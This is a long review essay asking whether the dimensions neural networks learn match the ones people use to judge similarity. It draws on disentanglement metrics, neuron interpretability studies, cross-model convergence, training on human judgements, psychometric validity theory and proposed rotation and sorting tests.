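High scores don't even guarantee that the network has separated the designer's factors. In the original β-VAE study, the network scored 99.2% on pictures of plain shapes. In *β-VAE Reproducibility*, Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues (2021) point out that this score leaves out shape, one of the five factors, and that the original team discarded the worst half of its training runs. Their own runs with the same type of network averaged 89% on the other four factors and 75% on all five. Ordinary principal components also scored 89% on those four factors.

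A newer type of network scored nearly 100% on four factors and about 90% on five. But when Fil and colleagues changed one latent at a time and looked at the pictures it redrew, generally only two of the five latents seemed well learned, and even those might have mixed factors. One possible reason is that a network can score 100% without a latent for every factor, because the classifier can work by elimination. If the network has latents for all the factors but one, and all of those latents have changed, the missing factor must be the one held constant.

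Other disentanglement scores have similar problems. Abdi, Abolmaesumi and Fels (2019), in *A Preliminary Study of Disentanglement With Insights on the Inadequacy of Metrics*, compared six methods using five scores. The method with the lowest combined score looked promising when they inspected its latents, so ranking the methods by score would have given a different order from ranking them by looking at the pictures. None of the six had truly separated the factors, though training time was limited and better-trained networks might have done better.

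The designer also influences the dimensions by choosing the network's size. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) describes training versions of an image network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. Whether a network has a general "car" dimension may therefore depend on how large its designer made it.

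### What a network uses and what people use

Cammarata argues that most neurons are much easier to interpret than researchers had believed. He examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves. He estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These shares depend on what counts as one job and how much weight is given to weak activity. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines.

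He also retrained InceptionV1 with a better architecture but the same size and training images. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99–100%.

At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what each neuron adds to a language model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, also describes neurons as units with concise descriptions and predictable activity.

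Some researchers doubt that this makes whole networks easy to understand. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep its predictions on a piece of text almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so explaining a single prediction may require understanding a great many neurons, even if each one is interpretable.

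The neuron findings are relevant to the rotation problem because, if single neurons have clear functions and mixtures of neurons mostly don't, a network's own axes are special in a way that comparing distances cannot reveal. Switching a neuron off can also show that the network uses it. But none of these experiments asked people to judge similarity.

Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 that helps produce the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. The neuron has a single, easily named function, but few people would call a password cracker and a Gospel writer alike. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends that researchers treat the mechanisms they find in a model as hypotheses about the world outside it, and test them there.

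People can also notice a digit's slant but give it no weight when judging similarity. If they compare an upright 3, a slanted 3 and a slanted 8, they may judge the two 3s most similar every time. InfoGAN's slant code would then be interpretable and accurate but irrelevant to their choices.

Similarly, height, weight, age and gender seemed to account for only part of how different the faces looked in the experiment with pairs of faces.

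Named dimensions can predict human data well without playing the same role in people and models. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) used ratings of meaning to explain how closely a listener's brain activity matches a speaker's. Ratings from language models explained this match about as well overall as ratings from people, but the dimensions that accounted for it were organised differently in the two sets of ratings.

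### The best case for interpretability

A dimension's name may be evidence that people use the dimension, though it isn't proof. The strongest support comes from Mahner and colleagues, who compared 162 vision models with 50 dimensions each (8,100 in total). They scored each dimension by how closely it matched its counterparts in the other models, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The scores ranged from nearly 0 to 0.54. Raters then labelled 1,059 representative dimensions.

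| | Least shared dimensions | Most shared dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Raters found no interpretable pattern | 78% | 4% |
| Main source of variation in scores | Differences between photographs of the same kind of object (about 71%) | Differences between kinds of object (about 78%) |

Suppose someone picks a dimension that is equally likely to come from the most shared group or the least shared group, and finds it interpretable. Since 96% of the most shared dimensions are interpretable and only 22% of the least shared are, there is an 81% chance that it came from the most shared group. Interpretability is therefore good evidence that other networks have a similar dimension.

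The more widely shared half of each model's dimensions also predicted human choices better, with 42% accuracy against 37% for the other half. Chance is 33% and the noise ceiling is about 67%, so the more shared half covered roughly a quarter of the distance between them and the other half roughly a tenth. Models with more widely shared dimensions still matched people better after the researchers controlled for how strongly the dimensions grouped photographs by kind of object.

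There is also reason to expect a connection because the raters are people. If they can see nothing in common among a dimension's top images, they probably don't rely on that dimension when comparing objects.

Interpretability is indirect evidence of psychological validity. Interpretable dimensions tend to be shared across networks, and shared dimensions tend to predict human choices better. This doesn't show that interpretable dimensions predict human choices better than equally shared ones that nobody can name, because the main comparison was between more and less shared dimensions, not between interpretable and uninterpretable ones. Raters called about the same proportion of dimensions purely visual at every level of sharing, so a name such as "green" is little help in predicting whether other networks have the dimension.

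The interpretable dimensions also don't have the most influence on which images a network treats as similar, since a model's unusual dimensions contribute about as much to its similarities as its shared ones do. Studying only the shared dimensions, which are mostly interpretable, would therefore miss much of what makes two images similar for the network. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a representation that many models share and one that people can understand.

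### Does agreement among networks imply agreement with people?

If networks with different designs and training data learn the same dimensions, people may have learned them too. This argument draws on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. As *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) summarises their reasoning, models' representations grow more alike as the models become more capable, because there is one underlying reality and any sufficiently capable model will learn to approximate it. People live in the same reality, so, the argument goes, they should share the dimensions that networks have in common.

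The world has many regularities, and people don't use all of them to judge similarity. For example, many networks might learn to represent the direction of the light because it affects so many pixels. People can also see where the light comes from, but they would probably ignore it when deciding whether two fruits are alike.

Researchers also disagree about how far networks converge. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes work by Gröger and colleagues, who corrected measures of agreement between models for chance. After the correction, larger models still agreed more about an image's nearest neighbours, but this trend largely disappeared in several measures of overall geometry. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds convergence in larger-scale relations as well as in neighbourhoods, but much less when the measure requires distances to match closely.

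*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that newer language models continue to become more like vision models, provided the captions used for the comparison are clean and informative. Language and vision models still agree far less than two models of the same kind do.

Even complete convergence would not show which dimensions the models use. Because of the rotation problem, two models could have identical distances and nearest neighbours but different axes. Mahner and colleagues' shared dimensions are more specific, but they too come from tables of similarities, and the rule against negative values determines their axes.

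Networks may also agree for reasons other than a shared reality. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights scored 0.864 on a standard measure of similarity, higher than the 0.612 for trained models. Some of the agreement between language models therefore probably comes from their common architecture. This objection applies less to the study of 162 vision models, in which untrained networks had almost no shared dimensions and architecture type made no significant difference. But Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models were mostly built for tasks people find useful, and that their images showed everyday objects. These human choices may explain some of what the networks share.

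Bux, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?*, show that models can agree even when there is no obvious property to agree on. They had six image-text models rank plain grey objects, such as chairs and jars, along axes defined by pairs of opposite words. The rankings correlated at 0.44 on average for geometric pairs such as "tall" and "short", 0.36 for stylistic pairs such as "modern" and "traditional", and 0.14 for pairs that don't plausibly apply to a grey shape, such as "loud" and "quiet". Bux and colleagues treat 0.14 as the level of spurious agreement. They warn that even the higher correlations don't imply agreement with people, whom they did not test.

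More direct comparisons suggest that convergence with people is incomplete. Mineault (2026) notes in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* that networks still account for only about half the variation in the activity of neurons in high-level visual cortex, a figure that has barely changed in ten years. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. One study he cites found that vision networks above about 70% accuracy in recognising objects become less aligned with both human judgements and neurons. Another found that agreement with human behaviour keeps improving with more training data, while agreement with neurons levels off.

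Mineault also describes an experiment in which Muzellec and Kar found it harder to predict a network's units from brain activity than to predict brain activity from the network. This suggests that networks represent properties the brain does not. Mineault argues that networks and brains could share a small core of dimensions while each network also has many of its own. If several networks shared some of the properties that the brain lacks, their agreement would be a misleading guide to the dimensions people use.

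## Can training on human judgements make a network's dimensions psychologically valid?

Researchers don't have to wait for a network to arrive at human dimensions by itself. They can use human judgements in the training, as Bechberger and Kypridemou proposed in 2018. Their hybrid method combines multidimensional scaling (MDS), which cannot place new images, with a network, which can:

1. Choose a small but varied subset of the images and collect people's similarity judgements about them.
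2. Use MDS to turn the judgements into coordinates.
3. Train a network to produce those coordinates from the images.
4. Give the network a further task on the whole collection, such as redrawing or classifying every image, so that it can't succeed by memorising the few images that have coordinates.

The network can then place any image in the human space. The researchers wrote that it can be said to have "at least some psychological validity" because human data shaped its training. They hoped the method would lead networks to encode properties that people infer from a picture, such as how soft an object would feel.

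### Sixty-four unfamiliar objects

Bechberger and Kypridemou tried a simple version with 64 pictures of unfamiliar objects, which participants in an earlier study had arranged on a screen by similarity. They took 2,048 features for each picture from a network already trained to classify photographs, and used a linear regression to convert these into coordinates. To get more training data, they made 1,000 altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping or blurring it. They left out one object at a time, along with all its copies, and predicted its position with a regression fitted to the other 63.

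For comparison, they repeated the procedure after shuffling the positions among the objects. These are the errors for a two-dimensional map:

| Method | Objects used in fitting | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, real positions | 0.053 | 0.227 |
| Regression, shuffled positions | 0.067 | 0.333 |
| Always guessing the origin | 0.441 | 0.441 |

When fitted to real positions, the regression had an error about four times as large for new objects as for those used in fitting, a clear sign of overfitting. It had to set 2,048 weights for each coordinate from only 63 different objects. Still, it placed new objects better when fitted to real positions than to shuffled ones, so the features contain some information about human similarity.

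The comparison with guessing the origin probably exaggerates this success. After shuffling, a new object's features carry no information about its position, so the regression should do no better than a constant guess, yet its error is a quarter lower than that of guessing the origin. The most likely explanation is that the error for guessing is a full distance, while the error for the regression is an average per coordinate. Dividing the guessing error of 0.441 by √2 would put them on the same scale and give 0.312, slightly lower than the shuffled regression's error, as expected. The same correction would also explain the results in four and eight dimensions. If the correction is right, the unshuffled regression explained a little under half of the variation in the positions of new objects.

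### Classifying sketches or redrawing them

In *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bechberger and Kühnberger (2021) applied the method to shape alone. They used 60 line drawings of everyday objects, for which 62 people had rated the visual similarity of every pair. They compared a network that learned to classify sketches with an autoencoder that learned to redraw them.

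In a four-dimensional human space, a regression on the classification network's features explained 52% of the variation in the positions of new drawings, compared with 26% for the autoencoder's features. Training each network to predict the positions alongside its other task raised these figures to 58% and 42%. The best result in any space was about 61%, which Bechberger and Kühnberger call "clearly not good enough for practical applications".

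The autoencoder, which learned without labels, was therefore the worse starting point. The classification network produced similar features for altered copies of the same drawing, but the autoencoder did not. Bechberger and Kühnberger suggest that an autoencoder must keep fine detail to redraw a picture, whereas a classifier can discard it. This explanation wouldn't apply to networks such as SimCLR, which learn without labels by matching altered copies of a picture.

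### Predicting how people sort rocks

The hybrid method worked better on rocks. *Training Deep Networks to Construct a Psychological Feature Space* (Sanders and Nosofsky, 2020) used the same 360 photographs and eight human dimensions as the later comparison with GPT-4o. Sanders and Nosofsky trained ten copies of ResNet-50 on half of the rocks and used a quarter to choose the settings. On the remaining quarter, the average of the ten networks' outputs explained 77% of the variation in the rocks' coordinates on the human dimensions.

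Sanders and Nosofsky then tested the networks on 120 new rocks and a different task, in which 125 people each learned to sort rocks into ten geological types. They put several descriptions of the rocks into the Generalized Context Model and checked how well it accounted for people's choices.

| Description of the rocks | Variation in choices explained |
|---|---|
| Coordinates from new human similarity ratings | 89.7% |
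| Coordinates predicted by the networks | 88.2% |
| Original ResNet-50 features | 78.1% |
| ResNet-50 features, reweighted to fit ratings of the 360 rocks | 79.7% |
| ResNet-50 features, reweighted to fit ratings of the 120 rocks | 86.1% |
| Human coordinates plus five rated properties | 93.6% |
| Predicted coordinates plus five predicted properties | 90.6% |

The predicted coordinates did almost as well as those from human ratings of the same rocks, although the human coordinates were more clearly better when Sanders and Nosofsky compared the likelihoods of the data. This is useful because the networks could place the new rocks without any human judgements about them.

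The similarity ratings had largely missed the five extra properties, such as the holes in pumice and the layers in slate. People seem to overlook these when they rate rocks for overall similarity but rely on them when they have to tell one type from another. A network trained only on similarity ratings will largely miss such properties too.

Sanders and Nosofsky treat their networks as "pure machine-learning models", judged only by their outputs, and do not claim that they work like minds. The outputs match the human axes only because the researchers chose those axes as training targets. An earlier team had rotated the axes to match people's ratings of single properties. Because of the rotation problem, the networks could in principle have learned axes turned by 45 degrees equally well, so successful training is no evidence that people use the target axes.

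### Predicting the 49 dimensions

In *A high-throughput approach for the efficient prediction of perceived similarity*, Kaniuth and colleagues extended the idea to everyday objects. Their method, DimPred, uses regression on a network's activations to predict each of the 49 dimensions that Hebart's team had found in people's odd-one-out choices. To find how similar two images are, it combines them with every possible third image and uses the predicted dimensions to calculate how often people would choose the third as the odd one out.

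Kaniuth and colleagues tested DimPred on 48 kinds of object that were absent from the training data. The similarities they predicted by combining eight networks correlated at 0.898 with similarities from new people's choices. On three older sets of pictures, for which people had rated or arranged the items instead, the correlations reached 0.843. But when all the pictures came from one category, such as furniture or fruit, no correlation was higher than 0.541. The 49 dimensions came from comparisons of very different objects and are much less useful for telling one chair from another.

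Reviewers for *eLife*, which published the study, praised its predictions but questioned what they reveal about people. One pointed out that earlier research had found the 49 dimensions, and asked whether the regression could also learn shuffled or arbitrary ones. If it could, the good fit might come from the training rather than from any human-like structure already in the networks. Testing on new objects partly addresses this concern, because a regression can't predict arbitrary values for objects outside its training data. But it might still learn many regular properties of images that people don't use.

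Another reviewer was surprised that DimPred improved predictions of activity in an early visual area of the brain, which is unlikely to encode object categories. The reviewer suggested that if one dimension were "things that are burning", a network might predict it from colour. Such a network could give a high score to an orange sunset and a low score to a pale blue gas flame. It would have learned a cue that usually accompanies the human dimension, and ordinary photographs might contain too few exceptions to reveal this.

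Kaniuth and colleagues replied that they meant the method mainly as a resource, not as a basis for strong conclusions about how networks resemble people, and that they would consider a shuffling test. Which cues the network uses may not matter to a researcher who needs approximate similarities for thousands of varied photographs.

### Retraining the network itself

Training a network to output human coordinates need not change the rest of its representation much, and DimPred doesn't change the network at all. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues instead retrained whole vision networks to make their similarities more human-like in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025).

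Training networks on human judgements is meant to correct their tendency to capture fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, but miss broader relations, such as dogs and fish both being animals. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a test using pictures of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most of the networks picked the cat, apparently because of the colours and textures in the pictures.

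The existing odd-one-out data cover too few images to retrain a large network directly. Lampinen and Greff explain that the network would overfit and lose many of its earlier abilities. The team therefore used a second network as a teacher:

1. They took a large image-text network, SigLIP, and fitted a linear transformation of its features to human odd-one-out data. They trained it to match how divided people were on each choice as well as which answer they preferred.
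2. They used this teacher to group photographs from ImageNet into clusters. They then drew millions of threesomes, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probability for keeping each pair together.
3. They retrained other networks, the students, to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

If the teacher gives the three pairs probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ and the student gives them q₁, q₂ and q₃, training reduces

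p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + p₃ log(p₃/q₃)

For example, if the teacher's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student's are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the total is about 0.20. It is zero when the two sets are equal.

To test the student networks, the team collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people at three levels of difference. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which each network picked the most popular human answer.

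| Objects in the threesome | Before retraining | After retraining | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The retrained networks could score higher than individual people because the score measures agreement with the majority, and most people sometimes disagree with the majority. The gains were largest for broadly different categories, as the team had predicted. The networks' outputs also matched similarity ratings and spatial arrangements from other studies more closely. When a retrained network and a comparison network gave different answers, every participant agreed more often with the retrained one.

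After retraining, the networks' uncertainty also correlated more strongly with how long people took to answer. For broadly different categories, the correlation rose from between about 0 and 0.18 to about 0.5. The students had not trained on response times, so this is better evidence than more odd-one-out choices would be. But it is not fully independent, because the teacher had learned from how divided people were, and people probably take longer over questions that divide them.

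Retraining had practical benefits too. When the networks had to learn new categories from one labelled example each, their accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. They also got better at recognising photographs that are unusually difficult for networks. These gains are a good reason to use the method, but they don't show that the networks' dimensions match people's, because a dimension can help a network classify photographs without playing any part in human judgement.

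None of these tests compared a student's individual dimensions with human ones. The probabilities that the student learns to match depend only on dot products between image representations, so the rotation problem applies here too. Only the objective's penalty for changing the weights favours particular axes, and those are the axes the student started with. Muttenthaler and colleagues have therefore shown that training can make a network's similarities more human, but not that it does the same for individual dimensions.

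Training a network to match people's similarity judgements might make its dimensions more human as a side effect. Sanders and Nosofsky describe a small network from 1993 that David Rumelhart and Peter Todd trained to reproduce people's similarity judgements of Morse code signals. Its hidden layer came to represent how long each signal was and whether it contained mostly dots or mostly dashes, the same two dimensions that MDS had found. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compares six modern vision networks and finds that those closer to people on broad similarities also tend to be easier to interpret. Six networks are too few to show that one causes the other, though, and an interpretable dimension need not be one that people use.

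### How much validity does the training provide?

A network trained on human data is only as psychologically valid as those data, however accurately it predicts them. If a human dimension is partly a product of the fitting method, the network will learn to predict that product. For example, someone could train one network on the 66 human dimensions and another on the 35 with which Mahner and colleagues predicted choices almost equally well, and both would have the same claim to be psychologically valid. With the 120 new rocks, Sanders and Nosofsky found that lightness and shininess clearly reappeared as human dimensions, but the axes for roughness and organisation correlated only moderately with people's direct ratings of those properties (0.54 and 0.57).

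The dimensions are also valid only for the objects and tasks covered by the human data. DimPred's difficulty with single categories and the rock properties missing from similarity ratings are both examples. Moullec and Douven (2024) argue in *Cheaper Spaces* that networks trained on human judgements remain expensive and do not generalise far beyond their training sets.

Testing a network on the kind of judgement it was trained to reproduce is also circular. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) reports retraining video networks on people's judgements of social similarity. After retraining, one network explained 16% of the variation in test judgements, up from 4%, with a noise ceiling of about 21%. This shows that the network learned to predict such judgements, but it is much weaker evidence that the network reaches them the way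 people do.

Defenders can reply that testing a network's predictions of judgements about new images makes the validation less circular. In Bechberger and Kypridemou's experiment, the regression fitted its training objects almost as well with shuffled positions as with real ones, and the difference became clear only with new objects. A network that succeeds on new images must therefore have detected something in them that varies with human judgements.

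Success on a new task is stronger evidence that a network's dimensions are psychologically valid. The rock networks, trained on similarity ratings, helped to predict how other people would categorise other rocks, so they had captured more than the way people use a rating scale. Psychologists have long tested human dimensions this way. *Food, mammals, & countries* describes studies that used dimensions from similarity judgements to predict how people categorise items and how typical they find them. A test further removed from similarity judgements uses brain activity. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) describes adjusting models of eight people's brain activity to fit human similarity judgements, then checking how this affects the models' predictions of that activity.

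But testing a network on new images and tasks doesn't rule out misleading cues. If burning things are usually orange in both the old and new photographs, a network that relies on colour will pass both tests. It could also predict how people sort the photographs into burning and non-burning things. Sanders and Nosofsky's categorisation test doesn't identify the axes either, for the same reason as in the later rock study.

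Agreement with people is more informative when the network wasn't trained on similarity judgements. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) describes a network that learned only to sort images into eight broad classes, which the researchers derived from the image-text network CLIP. Its similarities matched human ones better than those of any pretrained network in the comparison. People still influenced the result indirectly, since CLIP learned from human-written captions. But if eight classes are enough to match people this closely, much of what Muttenthaler's student networks gained from their teacher may also have been a better division of the world into broad groups, such as animals, food and furniture. A network could learn those groups without learning separate dimensions for the properties people use to compare things within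 a group.

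## What would establish that a learned dimension is psychologically valid?

Researchers can compute an image's value on a learned dimension exactly, but they have to infer from behaviour whether people use a matching dimension. Psychologists have the same problem when they make claims about attributes they can't observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence, so the standards they developed for mental tests are a good place to start.

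### What psychologists mean by validity

Some tests are easy to check against an outcome. If an employer uses a puzzle to choose workers, all that matters is whether people who do well at it also do well at the job. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) dealt with tests that no available outcome can adequately check. They used the word "construct" for the attribute the scores are supposed to reflect, and a test has construct validity to the extent that it measures that attribute.

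In their invented example, students' scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. But the scores also correlate at 0.45 with how tense other students rate them, and hardly at all with their social class or career aims. Anxiety explains this pattern better than ambition does.

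Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the laws that connect a construct to observations and to other constructs. For a latent that looks like roundness, one such law might be that people confuse objects with similar values, and another that they easily learn categories that separate high values from low ones. Unless researchers commit to predictions like these, no result could show that "roundness" is the wrong name for the latent.

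Cronbach and Meehl also say that dimensions extracted from a table of correlations can serve as a convenient frame of reference, but that anyone who calls them "real dimensions" takes on "a substantial burden of proof". The same applies to the axes of a latent space.

Validity is also a matter of degree. Suppose roundness and size are unrelated in a set of images, but a latent thought to represent roundness correlates at 0.4 with size. By Cronbach and Meehl's reasoning, at least 16% of the latent's variation (0.4²) is unrelated to roundness.

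Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguished convergent evidence, which shows that different methods of measuring the same attribute agree, from discriminant evidence, which shows that measures of different attributes do not agree too closely. In one of their examples, schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy and honesty. The courtesy ratings correlated at 0.74 with the honesty ratings, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings evidently depended heavily on the method, perhaps because popular children were rated highly on everything.

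By this standard, a correlation of 0.6 between a learned dimension and people's ratings of roundness is much weaker evidence that the dimension represents roundness if it also correlates at 0.6 with ratings of softness. The warning about shared methods also applies when researchers extract human and network dimensions with the same program.

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a stricter definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They want researchers to study how the attribute produces the scores, not how it correlates with other attributes.

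This definition can apply to a person's judgements, which should change when an object looks rounder to them, but not directly to a network's latent, because nothing in a person's mind causes the latent's values. Researchers would therefore have to show both that perceived roundness affects people's judgements and that the latent tracks perceived roundness.

*Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* (Hood, 2009) contrasts this definition with Samuel Messick's view that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from scores, not to the test. On Messick's view, it could be valid to use a learned dimension to predict which objects people confuse, but not to infer what they attend to.

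Human ratings need checking too. Schimmack points out in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. If a latent correlates weakly with ratings of roundness, the ratings may be at fault. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of thermometers, which people first accepted because the readings agreed with how hot things felt. People came to trust the readings more than the feeling because the readings were more consistent and fitted physical theory. A latent might likewise predict people's behaviour better than their own ratings do.

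### Is accurate prediction enough?

For some purposes, it doesn't matter how a network arrives at its predictions. Avitan and Golan give the example of brain–computer interfaces, which can be useful whether or not they reflect how the brain works. Some psychologists in the 1950s wanted to treat mental tests the same way, by listing how well each test predicts other things without saying what it measures. Cronbach and Meehl replied that people also need predictions for new situations, where nobody has measured the correlations yet. To make those predictions, they need some idea of what the test measures.

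Other researchers want evidence that people's minds use a dimension, but Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone may never provide it. Psychologists were debating whether people store mental images in a picture-like form or as abstract propositions, such as "these two lines meet at a right angle". Anderson pointed out that a representation predicts nothing until someone specifies the process that operates on it, and that a change in the process can make up for a change in the representation:

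1. In the original theory, a person encodes what they see as I, transforms it with a process T, and responds according to a rule D.
2. Let f be a one-to-one conversion of these representations into another format.
3. In the rival theory, the person stores f(I) instead. The process becomes T* = f·T·f⁻¹, which converts back to the old format, applies T and converts again. The rule becomes D* = D·f⁻¹.

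Both theories predict the same response to every stimulus. The argument also covers latent axes, because a rotation is one such conversion. In the earlier example of objects that differ in size and brightness, one person might store size itself while another stores coordinates on the rotated axes. If the second person's mind reverses the rotation before judging size, the two will always agree about size.

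According to Anderson, response times don't settle the matter either, because the rival process could run faster and may not need the extra conversions. For example, people take longer to tell a letter from its mirror image when the letter is rotated further from upright. A picture theory can explain this with a process that rotates a grid of dots in small steps, and a propositional theory can explain it equally well with a process that changes one number, the letter's angle, in small steps.

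Anderson still thought behavioural models were worth building, because most models fail to predict the data at all. He accepted that parsimony, efficiency and physiological evidence might narrow the choice. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's proof doesn't support his conclusion and that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively.

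Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, objected that psychologists do not treat two theories as equally good just because both predict the same response times. They prefer a theory in which the times follow from the number of steps the mind takes over one that calculates them from an equation.

Anderson's argument is strongest when there is only one task to explain. Suppose one set of axes, combined with simple rules such as "attend to this axis", predicts how people judge similarity, form categories and ignore irrelevant differences. A rotated set can match these predictions only with more complicated rules that undo the rotation in each task. This is a good reason to prefer the original axes, although it is evidence for the axes and the simple rules together, not for the axes alone. It is also a reason to run several kinds of test instead of collecting more data from one.

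### New images, people and tasks

Prediction is the easiest test to run. Researchers fix the network and any fitted weights, then predict new people's judgements of new images. A dimension fails the test if leaving it out doesn't make the predictions worse, or if something much simpler, such as the image's average colour, predicts the judgements equally well.

DimPred passed a test of this kind, but the test covered all its dimensions together. Success on a different task is more informative. Mahner and colleagues report that the dimensions they extract from similarities also predict other behavioural properties, and the rock studies showed that a space based on similarity ratings can predict how people learn categories.

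Researchers can also test discrimination by asking people to find the odd one out in an array of objects. If a latent describes perceived roundness, people should find the odd object faster when it differs more from its neighbours on that latent. The latent fails this test if large differences speed up the search no more than small ones, provided the task is hard enough for speed to vary.

A dimension that fails to transfer to one task may still be valid, because people use different properties for different tasks, as they did with the holes in pumice. Researchers should therefore specify in advance which tasks they expect a dimension to affect. Otherwise, they could explain away any failure.

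Accurate predictions from straight-line distances still don't identify the axes or, as the model-recovery simulations showed, even the right network.

### Rotating the learned axes

To test the axes themselves, researchers can rotate a network's space at random and see whether its match with people gets worse. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, did this with 12 language models. They used 13,372 words that people had rated for how strongly they relate to six kinds of sensation, such as taste and touch. For each kind, the test had three steps:

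1. Using some of the words, find the one unit in the model whose activity correlates most strongly with the ratings.
2. Measure how well that unit's activity correlates with the ratings of other words.
3. Rotate the space at random and repeat the first two steps with the new axes.

The correlation was 0.054 higher on the original axes than on rotated ones, and the original axes did better in 11 of the 12 models. If the model's axes were arbitrary, rotating them would make no difference on average. For ratings of emotional qualities, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is, the original axes had an advantage of 0.032 and did better in 9 models.

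De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation whose axes best matched the ratings. In all 12 models, those axes matched much better than the original ones did. The team therefore calls the original axes "partially canonical", meaning that they are better than arbitrary axes but far from ideal.

Vision networks may do better than language models. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, asked whether the axes of brains and networks are arbitrary. According to de Varda and colleagues, Khosla's team later found that the original axes of vision networks and of the brain's sensory areas come much closer to the best rotation than those of language models.

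The advantage of the original axes might come from how engineers build networks rather than from what the networks learn. De Varda and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs of language models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Before training, a model's original axes matched its partner's by only 0.003 more than rotated axes did, a difference that could be due to chance. By the end of training, the advantage had grown to 0.014, which is still small but mostly learned.

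Matching each unit with its best counterpart can make a wide network seem to match everything. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) illustrates this with two three-unit networks that have nothing in common and a six-unit network that contains a copy of every unit in the other two. Each small network gets a perfect score of 1 against the large one. In the paper's alternative, every unit in both networks must contribute equally to the score. Each small network then scores 0.5, because half of the large network's units have no counterpart in it. With this method, Khosla and Williams found that individual units in the deep layers of networks, and individual neurons in brains, correspond better than chance.

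Even if a learned dimension matches people's ratings of touch or taste, people may not use those properties to judge similarity. To test whether they do, researchers could give each feature a single weight, as Avitan and Golan did, then rotate the features and fit new weights. If the rotated features predicted similarity judgments equally well, the test would give no reason to think that people use the networks' original axes rather than the rotated ones.

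### Attending to one dimension

In a sorting task developed by the psychologist Wendell Garner, people sort objects by one property as fast as they can. A second property, which they should ignore, either stays the same, varies independently of the first, or varies together with it. If people can ignore the second property, they sort equally fast in all three conditions. If they can't, they slow down when it varies independently and usually speed up when it varies together with the first.

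In 1970, Garner and Gary Felfoldy found that people who sorted single colour chips by lightness couldn't ignore differences in saturation. They could ignore saturation when it varied on a separate chip beside the one that varied in lightness. This kind of sorting test is one of the standard ways to tell integral dimensions from separable ones.

Researchers could test a network's axes by asking people to sort objects by one latent while another varies, then repeating the task with the axes rotated by 45 degrees. Differences between objects should be equally easy to see on both sets of axes. If variation on the irrelevant axis slows people down less with the original axes than with the rotated ones, the network's axes have a special status for people. If it slows them equally in both cases, the network's axes have no special status, even if the two latents together contain everything people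 need.

People who can use a dimension after long practice may have learned it during the experiment. In 2001, Robert Goldstone and Mark Steyvers created arbitrary dimensions by blending photographs of faces, and found evidence that people learned to isolate one dimension from another as they sorted the faces into categories. Even when people can attend to a property, as with the slant of digits, they may not do so when they judge similarity.

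### Changing the image

Researchers can test whether a latent affects people's judgements by changing an image's value on that latent and measuring how the judgements change. The gloss study did this with series of generated images, but the researchers asked people about gloss directly. A test of similarity should use the edited images in an odd-one-out task or a comparable task, without mentioning the property.

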